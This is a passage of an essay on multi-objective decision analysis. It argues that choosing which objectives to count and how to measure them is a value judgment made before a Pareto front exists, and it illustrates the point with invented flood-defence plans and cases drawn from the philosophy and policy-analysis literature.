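# Choosing and Measuring Objectives as a Value Judgment Made Before Any Pareto Front Exists

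## Objectives, measures and the Pareto front

Multi-objective analysis is a family of methods for making decisions with conflicting aims, such as when a town wants flood protection but also wants to spend little. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes its version as a way to help decision makers choose rationally between options when their objectives conflict. Engineers use a more mathematical version, multi-objective optimization, to search sets of options too large to inspect one by one. Both let the decision maker discard any option that is worse than another on every objective. The remaining options form the Pareto front, named after the Italian economist and engineer Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923).

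Before an analyst can compute a Pareto front, somebody has to list the aims and decide how to measure them. The front can still look like a neutral description of what is possible, because computing it doesn't require anyone to say how much one aim matters against another. People disagree about how much of the decision the person who chose the aims and measures has already made, and lately about what follows when an AI system makes those choices.

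### The steps of an analysis

The analysis begins with objectives. An objective is something a decision should achieve, with a direction, such as "reduce flood harm". In principle it comes from the decision maker, the person or body whose decision it is and whose values should govern it. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), a paper on automating operations research (the use of mathematical models to plan operations), puts setting objectives before any modelling, because no model can be written down until people have established the decisions, objectives and requirements.

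Each objective then needs a measure, the quantity that stands for it in the computation. "Flood harm" has no unit, so an analyst might measure it as expected damage in euros a year. Choosing this quantity is called operationalization, and it includes deciding how to add up effects over people, time and chance. To add up flood damage over chance, for example, the analyst multiplies the damage from each possible flood by its yearly probability and sums the results. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) allows for natural scales such as fuel consumption, constructed scales such as the NCAP ratings of car crash safety, and direct panel ratings that have no defined scale.

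A constraint is a condition that an option must meet to be considered, such as a budget cap or a legal standard. The options that meet every constraint make up the feasible set. The analyst may list these options by hand, for example when a town has only a few flood schemes to compare, or let a computer generate them by varying a design.

One can compute the front only after choosing the objectives and how to measure them. The next steps are weighting, which means stating how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, and then choosing a solution. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) treats computing the front before the decision maker selects a solution as the canonical order, but there are others. DESDEO's *A primer on interactive multiobjective optimization*, the introduction to a software framework for such problems, distinguishes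 methods by whether the decision maker states preferences before, after or repeatedly during the search for good options. The primer defines the optimization problem by its objective functions, decision variables and constraints, so all of these methods start with an existing list of objectives.

### Dominance, formally

Let S be the feasible set and let f₁, …, fₖ be the measures, all written so that less is better. (To handle a measure where more is better, the analyst flips its sign.) Option x dominates option y when

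- fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i from 1 to k, and
- fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j.

In words, x scores at least as well as y on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options in S that no other option in S dominates. Mathematicians often reserve "front" for the scores of these options and call the options themselves the efficient set, but the distinction matters little here. The definition uses only the feasible set S and the list of measures f₁ to fₖ, and it contains no weights.

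Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, introduce the idea with four cars. A buyer who cares only about price and top speed can rule out a Lincoln that costs 60,000 euros and reaches 130 km/h, because a BMW costs 50,000 euros and reaches 210 km/h. The buyer cannot rank the BMW in this way against a cheap, slow Beetle or an expensive, fast Ferrari. Those pairs are incomparable because each car is better on one measure and worse on the other.

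### Four flood plans

The rest of the argument uses an invented example. A town compares four plans by what each would cost to build and how much flood damage the town could expect each year afterward.

| Plan | Cost (millions of euros) | Expected damage (millions of euros a year) |
|---|---|---|
| A, minor repairs | 10 | 9 |
| B, a wall | 40 | 4 |
| C, a reservoir | 80 | 2 |
| D, a restored wetland | 45 | 5 |

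The wall (B) costs less than the wetland (D) and leaves less damage, so B dominates D. No other plan is dominated. A is the cheapest plan and C leaves the least damage, so nothing dominates either of them. B is cheaper than C and more protective than A, so neither dominates B. The Pareto front is therefore A, B and C.

Option D, the wetland, is eliminated before anyone has weighed cost against damage. This is ordinary practice. Under the UK government's guidance on multi-criteria analysis, analysts can drop dominated options after scoring them and before setting weights. The guidance's example is an option that comes last on every criterion, which is a stricter condition than dominance. The wetland comes last on neither measure, because C costs more and A leaves more damage, but it is still dominated.

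The arithmetic behind the practice is sound. Let p be the number of millions the town would pay in construction to avoid one million a year of damage. A plan's total burden is then its cost plus p times its damage:

- A: 10 + 9p
- B: 40 + 4p
- C: 80 + 2p
- D: 45 + 5p

A has the lowest total when p is below 6, B when p is between 6 and 20, and C when p is above 20. D never has the lowest total, because 45 + 5p exceeds 40 + 4p for every positive p. The town can therefore discard the wetland without knowing its own p, provided it cares only about cost and damage as measured.

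Analysts have to find p by asking people. Swing weighting, the method the UK government recommends, has people compare the full differences between the worst and best options on each criterion. Safety matters a great deal to a family buying a car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight in that decision. In the flood example, cost swings from 80 million to 10 million and damage from 9 million a year to 2 million. A council that cared equally about these two swings would be treating 70 million in construction as equal to 7 million a year in damage, so p would be 10 and the council would build the wall.

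### What somebody chose beforehand

The proviso about what the town cares about is important. DESDEO states the assumption that a decision maker will always prefer a non-dominated option to a dominated one. If the residents also care about birds and the table has no column for habitat, that assumption can fail, and adding the column could put the wetland back on the front. The first choice is therefore which objectives to include. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe a shirt company that picks a textile supplier by minimizing cost and so moves to a factory with dangerous working conditions. They point out that nobody can tell from the model alone whether its designer overlooked the workers or left them out on purpose.

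Analysts must also choose how to measure each objective. They can measure "expected damage", for example, in several ways. The UK government's *FCERM projects appraisal guidance supporting documents* (the initials stand for flood and coastal erosion risk management) include separate guides on the mental health costs of flooding, on risk to life, and on effects on the natural and historic environment. An analyst who only adds up repair bills would get different figures for expected damage from one who follows all of these guides, and the two sets of figures could yield different Pareto fronts.

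A value can also enter as a constraint instead of an objective. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the official guidance on appraising public spending, allows three treatments of greenhouse gas emissions. They can be part of a project's objective, a success factor that every option must meet (for example, that a refurbishment must cut emissions by 25 percent), or a monetary cost that other benefits may outweigh. Laufer and colleagues explain that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another, so the optimum tends to be at the limit. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilized flats includes the minimum. In their city transport example, private firms might maximize profit subject to a required level of access for poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency might maximize access subject to a budget. Laufer and colleagues expect these arrangements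 to lead to very different levels of access even though both contain the same two values, but this is a thought experiment and they report no data.

Suppose the council in the flood example turns damage into a constraint, "no more than 5 million a year", and asks for the cheapest plan that complies. The answer is the wall, and there is no Pareto front to examine. With a limit of 3 million the answer is the reservoir, and with 9 million it is minor repairs, so whoever sets the limit chooses the plan. A constraint can also return a dominated option to the front. If the town has no right to build along the riverbank, the wall is no longer feasible, none of the remaining plans dominates the wetland (D), and D returns to the front. Similarly, in Emmerich and Deutz's car example, a buyer who refuses silver rules out the BMW, and the Lincoln returns to the front.

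Choosing an objective also means choosing whose outcomes count. The UK government's *Green Book* defines the social value of a proposal as its value to UK residents. On that definition alone, a flood scheme on a river that runs from Northern Ireland into the Republic gets no credit for keeping cellars dry in the Republic. Similarly, a town that counts only its own residents leaves out outcomes in the village downstream.

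The last item is the period of analysis, and official practice varies. East Devon District Council's *Appendix I Economic Appraisal* assessed a coastal flood scheme in England over 100 years, with benefits of £196.17 million against whole-life costs of £20.05 million. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' planning guidance of April 2000 set a period of up to 50 years, and up to 100 only for multi-purpose reservoirs. How much of the Devon benefit would remain over 50 years depends on when the avoided losses fall and on the discount rate, the rate at which analysts mark down later years. In the invented town, if the council treats a euro of damage like a euro of construction and adds up the years without discounting, p is the number of years. Counting 15 years favours the wall and counting 50 favours the reservoir, but the Pareto front is the same in both cases.

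These five choices make up the framing of the decision: which objectives are in, how each one is measured, and what becomes a constraint or stays out. Analysts check weights more routinely than they check the framing. The final step in the UK government's procedure for multi-criteria analysis is to vary the scores and the weights and see whether the ranking holds. In its worked example, raising one weight from 50 to 60 percent and trimming two others swaps the top two options. The final step does not vary the criteria, although the guidance calls it essential to validate them earlier with experts and stakeholders. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), a paper about the most capable AI systems, treats setting weights over a fixed list as the easier part and deciding which considerations and constraints belong in the problem as the hard one.

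### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Choosing the objectives is a value judgment" can mean several things. It may mean only that these choices need value judgments, because no fact about rivers or building prices settles whether the village downstream should count. It may mean that the choices change the front or the plan the town ends up building. Or it may mean that whoever makes these choices does more than supply means to somebody else's ends.

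A choice can require a value judgment and still not change which plans are on the front. Suppose the town decides to include mental health costs, and they raise every plan's damage figure by a tenth. The wall still dominates the wetland, with damage of 4.4 million against 5.5 million. The front can also change without any value judgment. If a hydrologist corrects an error in the flood model and the wetland's estimated damage falls from 5 million to 3 million, the wetland joins the front. So a change in the front does not by itself show that values caused it, and a proof that values are unavoidable does not show that they matter much in a given case.

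The claim about the framer depends on who had the authority and who was paying attention. If the council voted to count only its own residents and the analyst entered that instruction, the analyst supplied means, much like a surveyor measuring the plot a client points to. If the analyst settled the question alone because the spreadsheet needed a number, and the council never heard of it, the analyst did more than supply means. Much real work falls between these two cases. The UK government states that the *Green Book* "does not set these objectives", but it also tells officials that they may need to help decision makers form them.

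On the instrumental view, the decision maker supplies the ends, and the analysis only shows what can be had and what must be given up to get it. On the framing view, whoever chooses and measures the objectives has already made part of the decision. On the constructive view, decision makers form and revise their objectives during the analysis, rather than finding them ready-made or receiving them from the analyst.

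## The view that people set the ends and analysis only maps the trade-offs

### Reason as a servant of ends

The instrumental view rests on an old claim that reasoning can find means but cannot supply ends. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant cares what his accounts with somebody add up to only because he wants to pay what he owes. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another does not move a person who is indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where the passions include wants, fears and aversions of every kind.

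Hume did allow that people could call a desire unreasonable in two cases: if it rested on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it led someone to choose means that would not achieve the end. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste good will stop wanting it when he learns that it doesn't. Hume saw nothing to correct beyond these two cases, so he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. In the flood example, an engineer can talk the council out of wanting a wall by showing that it would collapse, but on Hume's account no engineer can show the council that it is wrong to care about birds.

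The American social scientist Herbert Simon (1983) argued in *Reason in Human Affairs* that nobody can derive a "should" from premises that only describe how things are. He compared reason to a hired gun that will serve any goal, good or bad. His example was expected utility theory, the standard mathematical model of rational choice. It assumes that a decision maker already has a consistent ranking of every possible future, and it does not explain where that ranking came from.

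Simon also thought that most "shoulds" are only subgoals and therefore open to argument. For example, a student may do well to borrow money to finish a degree, despite the rule "Live within your income". To show how far argument can go, he analysed Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Much of what is wrong with it is factual, such as its explanation of Europe's economic troubles, and could be answered with better evidence. But evidence could not settle who counts as "we", which Simon treated as a basic assumption about good and bad. A town faces a smaller version of the same question when it decides whether to count effects on the village downstream.

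Some philosophers reject the claim about reason altogether. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nothing can require people to take the means to their ends unless other principles direct them to adopt certain ends. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* adds that Hume himself may not have been a pure instrumentalist.

The instrumental view of multi-objective analysis can hold even if Hume was wrong about the limits of reason. If reasoning could prove that the town ought to care about its wetland, it still would not follow that a hired analyst may add that aim on the council's behalf without asking. The analyst's restraint can rest on the council's authority to decide. This is a better foundation than Hume's because it doesn't depend on winning a dispute that has lasted almost three centuries.

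### Robbins and Weber

The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses. Under this definition, he wrote, economics is "entirely neutral between ends". He imagined a community of pleasure-seekers who turn ascetic after a visit from a preacher like Savonarola, the fifteenth-century friar. The rent of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises, and the economist studies the new aims with the same tools.

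Economists can show how much of one aim people must give up to get more of another. Sir Josiah Stamp's railway company had decided to spare a sixteenth-century house in Birmingham instead of clearing it for sidings, and Stamp argued that attention to beauty would increase economic welfare in the long run. Robbins sympathized with the aim but found the argument too convenient. Sometimes people must choose between bread and a lily, he wrote, and those who choose the lily should not tell themselves that more bread will follow. A Pareto front makes this kind of sacrifice explicit, because nobody can move from one point on it to another without giving something up.

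Robbins's economist takes ends "as given in scales of relative valuation", so other people must supply both the aims and their weights. A Pareto analyst doesn't need weights to compute a front, which leaves one fewer place for the analyst's own values to enter.

Robbins gives neutral policy analysis less support than he first appears to, though. Colander points out in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?* that Robbins kept value judgments out of economic science but thought applied policy work must include them. A flood appraisal is applied policy work. Mongin (2018) goes further, arguing that neither value neutrality nor Hume's ban on deriving "ought" from "is" supports the strict separation of economics from ethics that Robbins wanted.

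The German sociologist Max Weber had already given a more careful account in *Die "Objektivität" sozialwissenschaftlicher und sozialpolitischer Erkenntnis* (1904), known in English as *Objectivity in Social Science*. He argued that an expert can tell someone who has an aim whether the available means could achieve it, and therefore whether it makes practical sense. The expert can also predict the side effects, so that the person knows how much they would have to give up of other things they value. The expert can even spell out the ideals behind the aim and check them for contradictions. But weighing the aim against the losses is up to the person who has to act, and no empirical science can do it for them.

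Weber held just as firmly that values decide what researchers study. Social life has countless features, and a researcher picks the few that seem significant in light of some value. But he thought a sound proof should convince even a reader who shares none of the ideals that made the question interesting, so he did not conclude that this selection makes the findings subjective.

Both halves of this apply to the flood table. The wall costs less than the wetland and leaves less damage, and bird lovers have to accept that as much as anyone. But the table has columns for cost and damage because somebody thought those were what mattered. People who cite Weber for the neutrality of analysis tend to forget this second point.

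### Why planners preferred to show the whole front

Engineers and planners adopted this division of labour in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Critical Essay on the Methodology of Multiobjective Analysis* (1983), Andrzej Wierzbicki thought the name "multiobjective decision making" was misleading, because none of the methods can settle a practical decision without people's involvement and approval. He preferred "multiobjective analysis". In the process he described, analysts usually generate a few options and decision makers choose among them.

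In *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives* (1981), a draft chapter for a handbook of systems analysis, Edward Quade warned that when an analyst weights several measures to combine them into one score, the weights largely reflect the analyst's own judgment. He thought the analyst has a strong influence even when decision makers work out the weights themselves with some guidance. He cited Harry Hatry, who had complained in 1970 that such scores hide value judgments in procedures that decision makers seldom see or understand. Hatry wanted analysts to display the alternatives and the major trade-offs instead.

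Jared Cohon and David Marks turned this preference into advice about algorithms. Their *A Review and Evaluation of Multiobjective Programming Techniques* (1975), written for water planners, sorted methods by when the decision maker states preferences, as DESDEO's primer still does. One group, which they called generating methods, computes the front, or a good sample of it, without using any stated preferences.

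The simplest generating method is the weighting method. With f₁ for cost and f₂ for damage, the analyst finds the plan x that minimizes

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)

and repeats this for many pairs of positive weights. The weights are only a search device here, and nobody claims that they express the town's values. For the four flood plans this amounts to trying every value of p, the town's price for avoiding one million a year of damage, and it finds A, B and C.

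The weighting method can miss undominated options, however. Suppose the engineers add plan E, a smaller reservoir that costs 60 million and leaves 3.5 million a year of damage. No plan dominates E, but E never has the lowest total. It beats the wall only when p is above 40, and it beats the full reservoir only when p is below about 13. The constraint method does find it. The analyst minimizes cost subject to a cap on damage,

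minimize f₁(x) subject to f₂(x) ≤ ε,

and repeats this for every relevant cap ε. A cap of 3.5 returns E, which might well be the plan the council wants, since it is the most protective one that 60 million can buy. Running all the caps and publishing all the results also takes away the power that a single cap gives to whoever sets it.

Cohon and Marks judged the methods on how much computing they need, how explicit they make the trade-offs and how much information they give decision makers. Methods that ask for preferences at the start do poorly on the last two criteria. A council that begins by declaring p = 10 gets the wall, but isn't told that another 40 million would halve the remaining damage. Members of public bodies also disagree, so there may be no single p to declare. The computation needed to generate the front grows steeply with the number of objectives, and Cohon and Marks recommended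 generating it mainly for problems with up to about three.

Faster computers have eased that limit, but analysts have to shorten a front that is too large to read. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* compares three rules for doing so and finds in experiments that the choice strongly affects which options are kept. One common rule, uniformity, keeps the displayed options as far apart as possible. The paper's own rule, directed coverage, limits how much any omitted option can outperform its best displayed substitute.

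Suppose the council can be shown only two of its original three undominated plans, and the analyst measures distance in millions of euros without rescaling. An analyst who selects for uniformity will show minor repairs and the reservoir, while one who selects for directed coverage will show minor repairs and the wall. The wall is best for a council with p = 10, but that council would never see it if the analyst selected for uniformity. The analyst sets no weights in either case but still influences the choice.

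### Keeney's value-focused thinking

Generating methods need a list of objectives, and decision makers seldom have a good one. Quade warned that they also mistake means for ends. An official may ask where to put a new medical centre when the real aim is better health services, which several neighbourhood clinics might provide more effectively. An analyst who takes the request literally will not consider the clinics.

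Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, proposed a way to get the list of objectives from the people making the decision. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), he argued that people usually start from the options in front of them, but should start from what they care about and use it to invent better options. The analyst asks what they would wish for if they had no constraints, what is wrong with the present situation, and what would make an option unacceptable, then asks why each answer matters. A councillor who wants a high wall may say that it would keep water out of people's homes, and that this matters because floods kill people and ruin their belongings. The questions stop when the councillor names something that matters in itself for this decision. Keeney called that a fundamental objective and the wall only a means objective.

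The analyst asks questions to find out what the councillor values. Keeney also gave nine properties that a good set of fundamental objectives should have. The flood examples in the table are invented.

| Property | What it requires | A list that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | The objectives express the basic reasons for caring about the decision | It includes "build a high wall", which is a means |
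| Controllable | They concern only consequences that depend on this choice | It includes "make the town prosperous", which depends mostly on other decisions |
| Complete | They include every fundamental consequence | It leaves out habitat, though residents care about it |
| Measurable | They are precise enough for someone to say how far a plan achieves them | It includes "respect the river", with no scale |
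| Operational | The analyst can gather the information in the time available | It requires a ten-year bird survey before a vote next spring |
| Decomposable | The analyst can treat each objective separately | It separates damage on the two banks, though residents care about the gap between them |
| Nonredundant | They count each consequence once | It includes repair bills and also total damage, which contains them |
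| Concise | There are no more of them than necessary | It has a separate objective for every street |
| Understandable | People can grasp and discuss them | It reports habitat as an index that only ecologists can interpret |

An analyst can check several of these properties without taking sides. Counting the same repair bill twice, for example, is a mistake whatever the town values. Completeness is harder to check, because only the residents know whether birds matter to them, and in experiments people have often omitted objectives they later called important. The properties can also conflict. If the analyst drops habitat because there is no time for a survey, the list becomes more concise and more operational, but the wetland drops off the Pareto front. Keeney's approach allows for a constructed scale in such cases, such as a rough five-step rating of habitat quality. The council should decide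 whether a rough rating is better than none, because an analyst who decides this alone is doing more than eliciting the town's values.

The nine properties also don't show whose values a list contains. A consultant could write a complete, concise and measurable list without speaking to anyone in the town, and researchers have used the same properties to grade lists written by AI systems.

### Stating the result as a conditional

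No interview guarantees a perfect list of objectives. Defenders of the instrumental view can best reply that an analyst can report the result as a conditional. Let O be the list of objectives with their measures, and let P(S, O) be the resulting Pareto front for the feasible set S. The analyst claims only that, given S and O, the undominated options are P(S, O), and doesn't have to claim that O is the right list. For the original flood table, the analyst would say, "If these are the available plans, and cost and expected damage as measured here are all that matters, then only A, B and C are undominated." Someone who thinks that other things matter can accept this statement and still favour the wetland.

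The philosopher Gregor Betz gives a general defence of this kind in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). The ideal is that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Betz bases it on democracy and personal autonomy, arguing that experts whose values shape their findings end up setting goals that citizens and elected bodies should set. Critics reply that scientists cannot meet the ideal because evidence is never conclusive. A scientist who asserts a hypothesis must therefore have judged the risk of error acceptable, they argue, and that judgment depends on how bad the error would be.

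Betz answers that scientists don't have to assert an uncertain hypothesis. They can report a range, a possibility or a conditional, and keep hedging until the claim is beyond reasonable doubt. A climate scientist who doesn't know how much the planet will warm can report the range the evidence leaves open, and politicians can then decide how much risk to accept. Betz's practical model is the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles uncertainty in its reports.

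He was writing about uncertain facts, but the same move works at least as well for disputed objectives. Once the numbers are in the table, anyone can compare them to check which plans dominate which. The numbers are still estimates, so they need the same hedges he gave uncertain facts. The conditional is therefore a complete answer to critics who charge that an analyst who publishes a front has asserted that only cost and damage matter.

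The analyst may still have influenced the decision. The conditional is true whatever list the analyst uses, so its truth is no evidence that the list is a good one. Suppose the analyst adds habitat and the wetland scores best on it. Then "given cost, damage and habitat, A, B, C and D are undominated" is equally true. A council may build something different depending on which of the two reports it receives.

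Quade borrowed an example from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter that shows how a recommendation can be correct for its stated aim and still mislead badly. Police catch more speeders by hiding at the roadside, but deter more people from speeding by patrolling in plain view. An analyst could truthfully report that hiding is best if the aim is to punish as many offenders as possible, but this would answer the wrong question for a city that wanted fewer accidents. Quade concluded that finding the right objective matters more than finding the best option, because a slightly inferior option does less harm than a study of the wrong problem.

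The people who use the result may also never see the condition attached to it. Wierzbicki observed that decision makers, and even experts, commonly have little time for analysts' detailed reports. Busy councillors are more likely to look at a chart with cost on one axis, damage on the other, and three dots. The axis labels show part of the condition, but the chart omits habitat, and it has no dot for the wetland plan because the analyst removed that plan as dominated. A councillor who has never heard of the wetland plan has no reason to ask about it. A councillor who objects to the list of objectives still doesn't know which plans would be undominated under a better list, and has to ask for another analysis to find out.

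An analyst can fix much of this by keeping dominated plans in the table, recording which objectives were considered but left out, and computing the front for more than one list. Quade describes an analysis for the Oosterschelde, a Dutch estuary, that came close to this. Everyone wanted protection from storm floods, but they did not agree on the many other objectives, which ranged from the survival of microscopic organisms to people's concerns. The analysts kept all of these in the analysis so that the parties could judge them for themselves.

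The instrumental view is most convincing in a case like that one. Even there, analysts can compute only some of the endlessly many true conditionals, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth computing. Weber's point about the selection of questions applies to that decision, which logic doesn't settle but the council can, if the analyst asks before the computing starts.

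## The view that framing the objectives already makes part of the decision

On the framing view, choosing which conditionals to compute is already part of deciding, because it settles which plans the council will get to weigh against each other. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A Pareto front exists only relative to a list of objectives and measures.
2. Neither the facts nor the mathematics fixes that list.
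3. Different defensible lists remove different options.
4. So whoever fixes the list has removed options on evaluative grounds before anyone does any weighting.

Premise 1 is a matter of logic, because dominance compares scores and scores require measures. Premise 2 is also mostly a matter of logic, though that depends on which facts one has in mind. Premise 3 is empirical and holds in some decisions but not others. The conclusion goes slightly further than the premises because it includes a claim about a person's reasons for acting.

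### A front without weights still needs a direction

Özer and Wolfert (2026) argue in *Ordering Is Not Deciding* that a Pareto front depends on preferences, even though its definition contains no weights. Before computing a front, the analyst has to give each measure a direction, either "less is better" or "more is better". For many measures people want neither. The paper's examples include noise, staffing levels and completion time, where the preferred value may be somewhere in the middle.

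An office is replacing its heating. The available systems cost between 10,000 and 50,000 euros and keep the rooms at 15 to 27 degrees, with every temperature available at every price. The staff want a cheap system and 21 degrees. If an analyst minimizes cost and maximizes temperature, the Pareto front contains a single option, 10,000 euros and 27 degrees. If the analyst minimizes temperature instead, the only option is 10,000 euros and 15 degrees. Both fronts exclude the option the staff want, 10,000 euros and 21 degrees.

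Özer and Wolfert constructed six problems, each with two measures and one or two people. One of the problems has the same structure as this example. For each problem, they computed the front for all four combinations of directions, pooled the results, and looked for the option with the highest total preference. In three of the six problems, that option was missing from the pool.

One of those three is less obvious than the heating example. Two people want opposite things on one measure, and each of them has a consistent direction. If their preferences are straight lines, so is the weighted total, and the best value is at one end of the range. If their preferences curve, the total can peak in the middle. For instance, let f run from 0 to 1, and suppose that one person's preference is √f and the other's is 1 − f². With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is

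0.6√f + 0.4(1 − f²),

which is highest near f = 0.52. In Özer and Wolfert's problem both people also want a middle value on the other measure, so the best compromise lies in the interior of the set of options, where none of the four fronts reaches.

Özer and Wolfert acknowledge that three failures in six invented problems don't show how often this happens in practice. They also use the comparison to recommend their own method, which maximizes total preference over all the options and so cannot fail a test that defines success as finding that maximum. An analyst can repair the Pareto method without adopting theirs. In the heating example, replacing temperature with distance from 21 degrees, where less is better, returns the option that the staff want to the front. More generally, the analyst can treat each person's satisfaction with each measure as a separate objective. For any positive weights,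 the option with the highest weighted total is then on the front, because any option that dominated it would have a higher total.

Their conclusion that Pareto-based selection cannot in general give trustworthy support therefore goes further than their examples justify. The examples do show that a front depends on preferences, even though it does not depend on weights. Somebody has to know what people want from a measure before using it to compute the front, and an analyst who wrongly guesses whether higher or lower is better may discard the best option.

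### What the facts leave open

Hume and Simon would both have accepted premise 2, since neither thought that facts alone could supply an aim. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973) gave a version of it for public policy. They contrasted the well-defined problems of chess and mathematics with the "wicked" problems of social planning, which have no definitive formulation. A town that floods may have too much water, too many houses by the river, or too many residents who can't afford to move. Each description implies different objectives, so the difficulty lies in formulating the problem. Rittel and Webber added that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. They thought nobody could sensibly call a social policy optimal without first attaching "severe qualifications".

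That last phrase is compatible with the instrumental view. Rittel and Webber can accept the claim that a solution is "optimal given this list" because it is severely qualified. They deny only that the list of objectives is given with the problem.

Even when people agree on an objective, they may not agree on how to measure it. *Pitfalls of Analysis* (Majone and Quade, eds., 1980), a collection on how policy analysis goes wrong, uses the example of better garbage collection. A city could measure it by the share of blocks free of health hazards, or by the number of fires in uncollected waste, rodent bites or valid complaints. In practice people often count the tons collected per worker-hour, which does not measure the quality of the work. Even with accurate figures for all of these, a city would still have to decide which of them define "better".

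Premise 2 needs one correction, because what the council wants is also a fact. If the councillors already know exactly what they care about, an interviewer could in principle find out and list it. The only value judgment left would be that the council's wishes should govern, which few people in the town hall would dispute. Premise 2 matters most when the decision maker's wishes are vague, divided or unspoken.

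### Two measures of flood harm

Two defensible lists of objectives may remove different options, depending on what the options are. In the example of the four flood plans, the reservoir might mainly protect an industrial estate, while the wetland slows the water upstream of the older housing. The analyst could measure flood harm in euros, as before, or by the number of households flooded in an average year.

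| Plan | Cost (millions of euros) | Expected damage (millions of euros a year) | Households flooded a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, minor repairs | 10 | 9 | 300 |
| B, a wall | 40 | 4 | 200 |
| C, a reservoir | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| D, a restored wetland | 45 | 5 | 150 |

If the objectives are cost and euros of damage, the wall dominates the wetland and the front is A, B and C. If they are cost and households flooded, the wetland dominates the reservoir, because it is cheaper and floods fewer homes, and the front is A, B and D. Both measures are reasonable readings of "reduce flood harm". A councillor who sees only the first front will never consider the wetland, and one who sees only the second will never consider the reservoir. An analyst who used both measures would keep all four plans. The engineer Downey Brill pointed out in 1979 that leaving out an objective can also hide the best plan.

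Majone and Quade describe a real river where the choice of measure had this kind of influence. Engineers on the Delaware Estuary Comprehensive Study, an American study of water pollution, measured water quality by the amount of dissolved oxygen, the traditional indicator in their profession. Oxygen was lowest in the industrial stretch between Philadelphia and Wilmington, so that stretch became the problem. The economists who did the cost-benefit analysis adopted the engineers' formulation without questioning it, and the agency ended up choosing among different levels of dissolved oxygen. Yet there was no reason to believe that any economically feasible level would make the river more suitable for recreation or other uses. The analysts also studied only the estuary, because that was their area of responsibility, although there were probably better alternatives for outdoor recreation elsewhere.

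The collection calls this preselection, a term from the historian of science Gerald Holton. The questions and methods people adopt at the start constrain the answer, often without anyone noticing. Analysts are often told not to accept a client's statement of the problem uncritically. Majone and Quade think that accepting one uncritically from technical experts is just as serious a mistake.

The Delaware case is good evidence that a measure can determine which alternatives an agency considers, but weaker evidence that it affects what the agency finally chooses, because Majone and Quade do not show what the agency would have chosen with a different measure.

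### From a good lead to a credit score

The Delaware case is also a problem for the argument's conclusion. The engineers narrowed the options, but it is hard to say that they did so on evaluative grounds, since they were following sanitary engineers' usual practice of measuring oxygen.

Passi and Barocas (2019) report a similar process in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. They describe a project there for a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit or short credit histories who want to finance a car, and sells those details to car dealers as "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

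The staff first argued about what quality was. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone on the business side agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers have different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. The data scientists then found they couldn't do this, because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and CarCorp gave dealers little incentive to do so.

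The two teams turned to credit scores, which strongly affect approval. American law does not let CarCorp get exact scores from credit bureaus without a person's explicit consent, so it had only approximate ranges, and only for about a tenth of its leads. The data scientists hoped to predict the rest. But the ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped (one might use 476–525 and another 451–500), so they could not be used as categories.

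Business analysts then suggested using only two categories, above 500 and below, because market research and word of mouth in the trade indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. But too many people scored between 476 and 525, and the models were at best slightly better than a coin flip at telling which of them were above 500. Free tax data did not help. Nobody could tell whether commercial data would help without buying it, and the company didn't buy it. About two months later the project stopped.

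By then "a good lead" meant a person with a score above 500. With this cut-off, a person with a score of 480 would never reach a dealer, even if some dealer would have lent to them, whereas the matching version gave nearly everyone some chance. Matching gives people more chances to borrow, but it also repeats the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that it was fairer. The cut-off might lead dealers to consider people unlike those they had financed before. Which version is preferable depends on what one values, but the staff never explicitly debated it. The changes came mostly from missing data, legal limits, cost and convenience.

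This was a single project that the company never put into use, and the team was trying to predict one quantity, not compute a Pareto front. Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects, but they chose this one because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible in it. The project is evidence of how people come to adopt a measure, and it suggests that the argument's conclusion should be reworded to say that whoever settles the list of objectives removes options in a way that only a value judgment could justify, whether or not that person made one.

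The reworded conclusion is a milder criticism of analysts, since they need not have introduced any values of their own. It is more worrying in one respect, because an honest analyst who checks for personal bias may find none even though the options are gone.

### The wrong problem and the wrong person

The argument also holds if the decision maker draws up the list of objectives. A council that tells the analyst to count only cost and damage has made part of its decision earlier than it may have realized. But the council had the authority to make that decision, so if the only objection to framing is that analysts take decisions that belong to other people, it doesn't apply here.

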